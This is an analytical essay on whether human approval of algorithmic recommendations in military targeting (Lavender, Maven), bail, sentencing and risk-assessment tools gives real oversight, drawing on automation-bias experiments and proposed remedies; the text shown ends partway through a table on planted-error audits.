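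In Catalonia, the original score may remain in the case even after staff override it. Público reported cases in which staff had lowered a prisoner's high score and justified the change, but prosecutors cited the original score in court to oppose parole. Singh and Castillo consider this outside the tool's intended scope. A judge may also give the staff's correction less weight, seeing it as one person's opinion and the computed score as an objective finding.

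## Experiments on people who review machine advice

Court and police records show how often people agreed with a machine, but rarely whether they should have. In an experiment, researchers choose when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how often people reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones. They can also change one thing at a time, such as how long people have to decide. However, no one's life or freedom depends on the decisions in these experiments, and most participants are students or members of the public.

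### Deciding whether to fire a missile

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments framed as drone warfare. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, but participants did not know its responses were random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

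When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 people in the online experiment did so 67% of the time. They reversed their decisions on whether to fire about as often. In the laboratory, people's first answers were right 72% of the time, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and accuracy fell to 54% in those cases. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

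Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have inferred that an adviser who objected half the time was faulty. That would have been hard to infer from 12 rounds, because two people who are each right 72% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will disagree in about 40% of cases. That is roughly five rounds out of 12, and the robot disagreed in six. Participants were also unsure of their first answers, rating their confidence at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right.

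Participants seem to have followed the robot because they thought it was competent. Those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, while giving it a physical body had no effect and making it more humanlike had only a small one. But the experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have yielded less to a colleague. Participants also formed their own view before hearing the robot's answer, whereas an officer who receives a nomination starts with the machine's answer and may have no independent view to compare with it.

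### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) compared machine and human advisers. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of its versions.

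People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for officers, a short introductory course could make them more trusting before further training made them more careful. This is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

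In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the advice they received, and the comparison group after 23%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

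A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so they have less reason to keep their answers than people who can recognise the aircraft. The overall rate of changed answers, like an override rate, doesn't separate corrections from new mistakes. The groups were also surveyed three years apart, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.

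These rates look much lower than Holbrook's partly because they include cases where the adviser agreed. Advice that is wrong at random half the time contradicts anyone in about half of the cases, however skilled they are. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, the cadets did so in about 28% of disagreements and the young members of the public in about 46%.

People may defer less when the question is a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advisers in military dilemmas, reports that participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, though few people would describe themselves that way. An officer approving a strike has to judge both what the target is and whether attacking it is justified. An officer who would never let a machine decide whether an attack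 is justified may still let it identify the target, and that identification can largely determine whether the attack seems justified.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Lack of time is an obvious explanation for poor review. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a Stanford Daily opinion article about military AI, cites an experiment in which a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint by two Wharton School researchers. Tripled odds do not mean that people under the time limit accepted three times as many wrong answers.

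Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, counting a small online replication. Each person answered seven questions on which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and they did so on about half the questions. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

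The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot rejected its answer. Its two columns correspond to the detection rate, *d*, and the false rejection rate, *f*.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | Correct answers rejected (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| 2: no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
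| 3: payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

The 30-second time limit hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted, but they rejected more of the correct ones. Under the limit, they were about as likely to reject a correct answer as a wrong one, so their approval was little evidence that an answer was correct. This finding is tentative because the limit's effects on correct and wrong answers did not differ significantly. Some of the extra rejections may also have come from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as an incorrect answer.

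The tripled odds come from a pooled analysis of the cases in all three experiments where the chatbot was wrong. The reported shares imply that under the time limit, acceptance rose from about 76% to 80%, while rejections followed by a correct answer fell from about 18% to 6%. The ratio of acceptances to such rejections therefore tripled, mainly because people who distrusted the chatbot no longer had time to solve the problem themselves. The estimate's margin of error is wide, running from almost no change to nearly a tenfold increase. The lost time would matter more to a bail judge, who has to choose an alternative to a rejected recommendation, than to an officer, who only has to refuse a strike.

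The acceptance rates also exaggerate the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got only 46% of the questions right, so many of those counted as following a wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake unaided. A better measure of the harm is accuracy, which fell to 32% on questions where the chatbot was wrong and rose to 71% where it was right. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

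In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected twice as many of the machine's wrong answers as the other participants did, and rejected fewer of its correct ones, so some of the usual deference must have come from a lack of effort. They still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped, and few targeting officers get feedback that fast.

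### Why people miss rare errors

In all these experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. By the Israeli army's own check, Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, and a newer system might be wrong much less often. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need more convincing before they report something. For someone reviewing recommendations, that would lower *f* as well as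 *d*.

Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of a more accurate machine's errors, but that doesn't usually make the final result worse. Suppose people missed a machine's errors at the same rates as they missed tools. Among 1,000 recommendations, they would miss 16 of the 100 errors made by a machine with a 10% error rate, and three of the ten made by a machine with a 1% error rate. The result gets worse only if the miss rate grows faster than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate fell only from 10% to 8% while the miss rate rose from 16% to 30%, 24 errors would get through instead of 16.

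The reviewer in the first comparison still has to check 1,000 recommendations but now prevents seven errors instead of 84. The reviewer or their employer could understandably decide that careful checking is no longer worth the effort.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. This resembles the prevalence effect, but a steady record also gives people a reason to trust the machine. Examining a target file also differs from scanning a picture for a tool, so the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment are only illustrative for targeting.

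### Stereotypes and sitting judges

The best-known laboratory experiments on pretrial risk scores are a series by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, published from 2019 onwards, with laypeople instead of judges. The tool more easily led participants to raise their estimate of a defendant's risk when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white (summarised in Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*). A score can thus widen a racial gap even if it is the same for both defendants. But in Kentucky's court records, most of the racial gap in how often judges followed recommendations came from differences between judges, so the laboratory result may not explain much of what happened there.

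Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions to test one form of selective use, "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Members of the public did this, but no more with an algorithm's advice than with a human expert's. The pattern did not appear in a repeat of the test with civil servants. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. If so, the result might not hold for civil servants elsewhere, or for Dutch ones a few years later. None of the three experiments found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

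Yacoby and colleagues studied real judges, though only eight, from two American states that use the Public Safety Assessment, the tool from the Dane County trial. The judges had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench. In video calls of about an hour, they thought aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants, completing an average of 4.4 cases each. After each decision, the researchers tried to show how sensitive the tool was to small changes by showing the judges how its recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different, such as one fewer missed court date.

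At first the judges took the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because the defendant in front of them had not changed. More training before the second set of four interviews made no difference. Only one judge said that a large change in the recommendation would make them question the tool.

The judges differed in whether and why they followed the tool. One accepted its recommendation when the score was very low or very high and examined the details when it was in the middle. Another followed it for consistency when they disagreed with it only slightly. A third said, "I never look at these, honestly", and considered the tool invalid for domestic violence. A fourth said that judges had "been asked to go with the PSA" because someone was trying to assess its effectiveness. Researchers who evaluated that court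 from its records could mistake compliance with their own request for trust in the score.

Every judge saw the recommendation before deciding, so Yacoby and colleagues could not measure its influence.

### Trust, haste and blame

Reviewers may accept a machine's recommendation because they trust the machine, lack the time to check it, or fear blame for refusing. The record looks the same in each case, but the reviewers would respond to different changes. Those who trust the machine should accept fewer recommendations after learning that it is often wrong, and those in a hurry should do better with more time. Those who fear blame may already know that a recommendation is wrong, and will accept it until approving becomes riskier for them than refusing.

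Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment is the cleanest test of trust because it randomly varied the description of the adviser's testing and training. They found that the description affected how people used the advice. Holbrook's evidence on trust is weaker, since people who rated the robot as intelligent may have been more agreeable in other ways. Shaw and Nave's second experiment is the best guide to the effect of haste because it assigned the time limit at random. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time too, but they also varied how much of the aircraft was hidden.

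None of these experiments isolates the effect of blame. No participant could lose an election or a promotion over a wrong answer, so fear of such consequences cannot explain why they deferred. Trust and lack of effort are evidently enough to produce a great deal of acceptance, but blame could still matter a lot at work. The best evidence that it does remains Albright's study of Kentucky's bail records. An experiment could test this by giving judges identical cases and scores and telling half of them that their names would be published with their decisions.

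Fear of blame could also make reviewers refuse more often. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. An officer worried about blame might turn down a doubtful strike, unless superiors are shouting for more targets, as B. said his were.

Some agreement has other causes. B. and the judge who had been asked to follow the tool were both doing what they were told. People may also come to share the machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, when they no longer had any advice to trust or blame. Reviewers who have learned a machine's mistaken standard could examine each case carefully, with plenty of time, and sincerely approve its errors.

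### From volunteers to officers and judges

Professional experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Professionals can also reject correct machine output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian when the ship's crew shot it down in 1988.

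The experiments are better evidence that people defer to wrong advice than of how often officers or judges do. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a brief look at each image, while an analyst may have training and a file of evidence. But the analyst usually sees the machine's proposal first, works with the same system every day and encounters fewer errors, all of which could increase deference. It is unclear which set of differences matters more.

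The randomised trial in Dane County is a better guide to how bail judges behave than any of this laboratory work. Showing judges the score raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. No armed force appears to have published a comparable trial with serving officers, and Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in the military as limited. The closest substitute for targeting is their study of cadets, who had a few seconds to recognise an aircraft, with no lives at stake.

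## Whether the decision is still human when approval is a formality

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. In its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission calls "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" a growing concern. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was a serving officer.

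The military, court, prison and police procedures differ in more than speed. A question mark in the table means that the sources on that case don't settle the point, though an answer may exist elsewhere.

| Case | What the machine outputs | Cases per reviewer | Time per case | Information beyond the machine's record | Cost of refusing | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, early in the war | Rating from 1 to 100, then a list of names | Dozens a day (one officer) | 20 seconds (one officer); 3 minutes to 5 hours in other accounts | The suspect's voice; more in some units | ?, but superiors wanted more targets | None for junior suspects, according to officers |
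| Maven, Minab strike | Recommended targets | ? | ? | New images and public websites; unclear if anyone looked | ? | Unpublished Pentagon inquiry; UN mission |
| Kentucky bail, 2011–13 | Risk level, with "release" for low and moderate | ? | A few minutes | Pretrial officer's account of the alleged offence | A reason of a few words | Court records, but only for people released |
| Virginia sentencing | A tick for alternative punishment | ? | ? | The whole case | None | Studies of reconviction |
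| Pennsylvania sentencing | "NA" or "Additional Information" | ? | ? | The whole case | None reported | Checks of the tool, not of single decisions |
| RisCanvi | Five risk levels | ? | ? | ? | Written reasons | Parole judge; returns to prison |
| VioGén | One of five risk levels | ? | ? | The officer's contact with the woman | Officers may raise a level but not lower it | Reassessment after 72 hours to 60 days |

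The caseload column has the fewest entries. Only the Israeli officer B. says how many cases one reviewer handled, so most claims that reviewers are overloaded are inferred from totals.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and her co-authors argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome (causal power) and know enough about the situation to see what needs changing (epistemic access). They must also control their own attention and actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

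The conditions help explain the detection rate, *d*, and the false rejection rate, *f*. If nobody acts on a reviewer's refusals, both rates are in effect zero. A reviewer who has power but no useful information can reject as many cases as they like, but *d* will equal *f*. Bad intentions can push *d* below *f*. The paper's example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour.

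| Case | Power to change the outcome | Access to information | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, voice check | Could reject women; unclear for men | Failed: a voice cannot show that a man is a civilian | In doubt: pressure for more targets |
| Maven, Minab strike | Present | Failed: the record was out of date | ? |
| Kentucky bail | Present | Partial: a short call without the defendant | In doubt: judges face election |
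| Virginia sentencing | Present | Partial: a full case, but a weak score | In doubt: unexplained racial gap |
| Pennsylvania sentencing | Present | Failed for the tool: most judges did not know how it worked | ? |
| RisCanvi | Present | In doubt: reoffending is hard to foresee | ? |
| VioGén | Partial: upwards only | Partial: depends on what the woman discloses | ? |

The table has no column for self-control because none of the sources on these cases measured reviewers' attention or fatigue. A short review does not prove that the reviewer lacked self-control. Sterz and her co-authors consider a worker who hits a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone to be self-controlled, and such a worker can be an effective overseer. B.'s twenty seconds were inadequate because he could learn too little in that time.

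The entry on Lavender officers' intentions is a judgment about their role, not their character. The paper warns of a conflict when one person both uses a system and oversees it. For example, a personnel manager must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. An officer has a similar conflict when superiors want more targets and the officer is also supposed to remove wrong ones.

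These reviewers lacked adequate information more often than they lacked the formal power to refuse. A rule that reserves the final decision for a person secures that power, but most of the reviewers already had it.

### Whether oversight rules ask for something people cannot do

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some emphasize human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require, because they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Explanations of how a tool works can even increase people's trust in its mistakes. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be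 correct three times as often as they were.

Green's second argument follows from the first. If review does not catch a tool's errors, requiring it makes a bad tool look safe and lets agencies adopt the tool with less scrutiny. He cites a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing.

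The law can also reward companies for having a nominal reviewer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to a proposed European directive on AI liability that excluded systems in which a human played a role. The proposal, which the EU later withdrew, gave companies a reason to say that their systems had a human in the loop without saying what that human did.

Green's evidence better supports the claim that people "often fail" to oversee these tools well than the claim that they "cannot". He cites an evaluation of a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also wrote that American judges typically override risk scores in harmful ways, but that was before the results from Dane County, where the judge set needless cash bail less often than the tool would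 have. In the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten did better than the tool. Some people can evidently oversee some tools well, and Green says it is an open question how far oversight can be improved.

His deeper reason for doubt is that judging a machine's prediction is harder than making one's own. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes a similar argument that human review loses much of its purpose unless the reviewer redoes the machine's work, and that redoing it defeats much of the purpose of having the machine.

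The dilemma holds only where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Finding a thousand targets across Iran takes enormous work, but a recent photograph or an internet search can show that one of them has become a school. Reviewers have no comparable fact to check when they judge whether a prisoner will reoffend in three years. Human review could therefore help more at Minab than in a Catalan prison, although in both places the people who approved the record seem to have added little.

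Green's argument about legitimacy holds even if review works. A reviewer who corrected every false match would make facial recognition more accurate, but that would not satisfy someone who objects to police surveillance itself. The argument gives a reason to reject certain tools, but it doesn't show that review is worthless for the rest.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The operator's presence then protects the system and the people who chose it.

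Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief has also admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could still have investigated more thoroughly before the arrest. They and the chief can all be at fault, since blaming the chief more does not require blaming the officers less.

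Bail judges hardly fit Elish's description. They have real power over the outcome, and if Albright is right about Kentucky, some of the blame shifts from the judge to the recommendation, not the other way around. Minab does not fit well so far either, because blame in the published accounts is spread too widely for anyone to have become the obvious scapegoat.

Defenders of approval steps say that naming the person who approves a decision at least keeps someone answerable. This is a benefit in court, where a judge decides under their own name and a defendant can appeal. The benefit is smaller in targeting, where outsiders rarely learn who approved a strike. Being answerable is also different from deserving blame. According to Sterz and her co-authors, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, enough knowledge, and control of their own actions. A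 reviewer who saw only a false record can fairly be asked to explain the approval, but not blamed for failing to see a school that the record did not show.

People who lack a real choice also seem to notice it. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had one. If reviewers at work feel the same way, requiring their signature may do little to make them careful.

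### When a rarely used veto is worth having

A rarely used veto can still prevent a disaster. American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report, but officials stopped them. If those officials had approved every other operation that year, their override rate would have been tiny, but their review would still have been worthwhile.

The defence depends on which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 2,000 recommendations, and four of those errors are grave, each doing 1,000 times the harm of an ordinary one. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the total without review is 4,196 units.

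| What the reviewer rejects | Override rate | Detection rate for all errors | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four grave errors | 0.2% | 2% | 196 |
| 100 ordinary errors | 5% | 50% | 4,096 |

The reviewer who rejects four cases removes 95% of the harm, while the one who rejects 100 removes about 2%, yet by the usual measures the first looks like a rubber stamp and the second looks diligent. Override and detection rates therefore don't show whether a veto is worth having unless we also know how often the reviewer catches the grave errors.

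Grave errors are not always easy to see. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship might attract a second look because it is unusual, but one supposed naval building among more than a thousand targets does not stand out. The voice check in Gaza could never reveal that a target was a civilian man or boy, so it could not prevent that error. Rarity alone is less damaging, since people in Jeremy Wolfe's search experiment still found most of the tools when they were rarest.

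A veto can also affect decisions without being used. Analysts who expect a commander to ask for two independent sources will bring two, which leaves the commander little reason to refuse. This is a good reply to critics who treat constant approval as proof that the commander merely ratifies the analysts' decisions, but it holds only if the analysts expect a real check. Software does not prepare a better case because the reviewer is strict, though the people who tune it might improve it for that reason.

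Defenders add that approval slows the system down. The Cipher Brief agrees that requiring a human decision limits the cycle to human speed, and describes this as a safeguard but also as a disadvantage against an enemy who accepts no such limit. Its main example is cyber defence, where a patch may wait for human review while an attacker's software exploits the flaw. The article acknowledges that the argument is harder to make for lethal force.

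Approval slows a process more when each check takes longer. In a twelve-hour shift, one officer could approve 2,160 names at twenty seconds each, or 144 at five minutes each. A twenty-second check could hardly limit the number of strikes the way a five-minute check would have. But delay does not always protect people. In Gaza, some bombs killed other families because officers had last located the target hours earlier, and a defendant may be held in jail while waiting for a careful decision.

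### Decisions made before the case reaches a reviewer

If the person who approves a decision has little say in it, someone else may already have made it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, an essay that followed the Lavender investigation, cites experts who reject the idea that machines took over the killing in Gaza. They blame human decisions made higher up, such as whom the army was allowed to kill in their homes and how many civilians could die in each strike. The journalist Brian Merchant told the magazine that "the problem isn't with the AI" but with what it lets militaries do, because it gives them a rationale for violence they already wanted.

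In Gaza, whoever adopted Lavender's lists after the sample check knew, or could have known, that about one name in ten was wrong. An officer who accepted a single name took a one-in-ten chance of a mistake, while the people who adopted the whole list could expect thousands. They also had more time and power than B. to do something about it. On the Sterz conditions, they were better placed to be responsible than he was.

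Merchant's remark still understates the software's part. Without the software, the army could not have named tens of thousands of junior suspects in weeks, so an order to target all of them would have had much less effect. The software's capacity mattered in turn because commanders chose to target junior suspects.

The upstream view fits Minab less well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and observes that people can lose it at one level while others keep it at a higher one. By this definition, Israeli commanders who wanted many junior militants dead and accepted the errors kept control even where B. had none. If nobody in the American command wanted to hit a school, commanders there lost control of part of the outcome too. They chose the pace of the campaign, and senior officials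 cut the staff who might have caught the mistake, but neither choice was a decision about that building.

Kentucky's legislature decided that a score of 13 should mean "release", but judges refused about half of the time, so they still made most of the decision. VioGén's designers had more influence, since they set the cut-offs, partly to match the number of police available, and officers reportedly left most risk levels unchanged.

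A general decision also can't replace a judgment about the particular case where the law requires one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) sets out the rule that attacking forces must do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective. An officer who sets an acceptable number of civilian deaths has not verified anything about a particular house that is later bombed.

Moving the decision up the chain therefore makes more people responsible without clearing the ones below. B. could not have known which men were civilians, so it would be unfair to blame him for misidentifying any one of them. But he knew his check would miss most errors, and he kept doing it. How much blame he deserves for that depends on what would have happened to him if he had refused, which Abraham does not report.

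Perhaps none of these people is criminally liable. Human Rights Watch says that serious violations are war crimes only when individuals act deliberately or recklessly, whereas a government that breaks the laws of war owes compensation for the loss. If a dozen reviewers were each a little careless, the state could owe compensation without any individual being guilty of a war crime. Commanders would be more exposed to prosecution if they ignored warnings about old data, as CNN's sources allege. The UN mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, though Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

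### People also ratified proposals from other people

Officials approved other people's proposals as a formality long before AI. Judges have long set bail in hearings that last a few minutes, and they sentence many defendants after lawyers have agreed on a plea. According to Albergotti, the Minab compound probably came from a list that people had compiled and military lawyers could scrutinise. If officials checked human proposals no more carefully than they check AI proposals, critics may be blaming software for a problem that existed before it.

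A tool may also predict better than the person who reviews its output, as Kleinberg and co-authors' 2018 simulation of bail decisions suggested. A judge who simply approved such a tool's recommendations might do more good than one who thought hard about every defendant. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This was clearest where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

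A person with a good tool can do worse than the tool alone and still do better than they did before they had it, so Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow. But the finding counts against adding a reviewer to a superior tool on the assumption that the reviewer must help.

The objection is strongest for bail, where a tool and a judge can be compared on the same prediction, but someone still has to choose how much risk justifies jail. Nobody has published a comparison of Lavender with the slower procedure the army used before the war, so the officers who preferred the machine to a grieving soldier were guessing that it was better.

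Scale is the main remaining difference. When analysts assembled the evidence for each name by hand, the work limited the list to a few dozen people, whether or not the final approval was careful. Software removed that limit, so the approval step had to stop errors that the old procedure would never have had time to produce. Software can also repeat a mistake more uniformly. Once Lavender's training examples included civil defence workers, it could make the same mistake about every similar person in Gaza, whereas separate analysts would probably not all have made it. But people who share one database can also repeat an error, as Minab shows.

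Officials offer human approval as a reason to accept these systems, and the long history of ratification does not excuse them if that assurance is false. If the approval adds nothing, they have to defend the system on its own record, which for Lavender means defending a list on which one name in ten was wrong.

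## Rules and procedures meant to make approval count

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a reviewer catches errors depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how well the reviewer can spot them, and whether the reviewer's intervention works. Most proposed rules try to make the reviewer more careful. That can help a judge who follows a score out of habit, but it can't help an officer find an error when the file contains no sign of it.

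### Judging first and giving reasons

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer, so that they can compare the two. A bail judge could hear the facts, note "release" or "money bail", and then hear the risk level. Making the note takes a few seconds, and the court would learn how often the score changed the judge's mind. The judge would also find it harder to cite the score as the basis for a decision already made.

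The experimental evidence is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional finding agreed less often with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. That raises both the detection rate, *d*, and the false rejection rate, *f*. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and still reversed more than half of their answers when the robot disagreed. A judge with a full file may hold a first opinion more firmly.

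Another proposal is to require reasons for agreeing with a recommendation as well as for departing from it. Kentucky required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, and RisCanvi's validators explain the levels they change. Such a rule makes agreeing easier and less open to blame, and requiring reasons for both would remove that difference.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) gives this some indirect support. In a simulated flying task, participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. But they expected to answer for how well they did, while a duty to write something in every file may produce only stock phrases. Kentucky's judges met such a duty by writing "flight risk". If the software that proposes a strike also drafts its legal justification,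 as Claude reportedly does in Maven, the written reason may show nothing about what the officer thought. It would be better to have reviewers record which fact they checked and where they found it. At two minutes per target, this would add about 33 hours of work for 1,000 targets.

### Limits on caseload and haste

Caps on cases and minimum review times are meant to help reviewers who could find errors but have to hurry. In medicine, American federal rules let a laboratory technician examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. At that limit, the technician has an average of almost five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the smears that technicians pass as negative. Rules for targeting and sentencing could similarly require a second review of some approvals. Otherwise, superiors tend to review only refusals and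 approvals that have already gone wrong.

The smear rules show that an authority can enforce a cap, but not how many errors a cap would prevent in a court or a targeting cell. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a time limit mainly made people reject more correct answers, so a longer review might do more to lower *f* than to raise *d*. Reviewers can also easily meet a minimum time by leaving a file open. A minimum time would not have helped B. unless the army had also given him something more useful to check than a voice. Caps and minimum times require more staff or fewer decisions, and in court a longer queue can mean more nights in jail.

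### A second reviewer with separate sources

A second person added as a safeguard may only repeat the first person's mistake. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not flagged, and to follow its wrong instructions.

A second reviewer should make more difference when the two reviewers use separate evidence. Suppose each reviewer catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct proposals, and either can block a proposal. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75% of errors and wrongly reject just under 10% of correct proposals.

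A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 comes close to this idea. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law, except in missile defence. Such a rule would have been a large change in the first weeks in Gaza. It might not have helped at Minab, because people had probably put the compound on the target list and the rule would cover only AI-generated targets. Even if it had applied, a commander could have "verified" the school against the old database entry, which was a human source. The rule would need to require recent evidence that does not come from the record under review. It would also need safeguards against commanders weakening it in a hurry, since the Israeli army reportedly cut its requirement from two pieces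 of human intelligence to one when the war began.

### Planting errors

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and a message then tells the screener that it was a test and whether they caught it. Besides measuring *d*, these tests make screeners see threats more often, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. In a 2007 follow-up to their work on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The bursts made people readier to report a target, which also leads to some extra false alarms.

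An auditor needs to know how many planted errors it would take to tell a reviewer who catches 50% of them from one who catches 80%. The table shows how often each pass mark would mislead the auditor. It assumes that each planted error is equally hard to spot, so the number caught follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a coin that may be biased.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that the 50% reviewer passes | Chance that the 80% reviewer fails |
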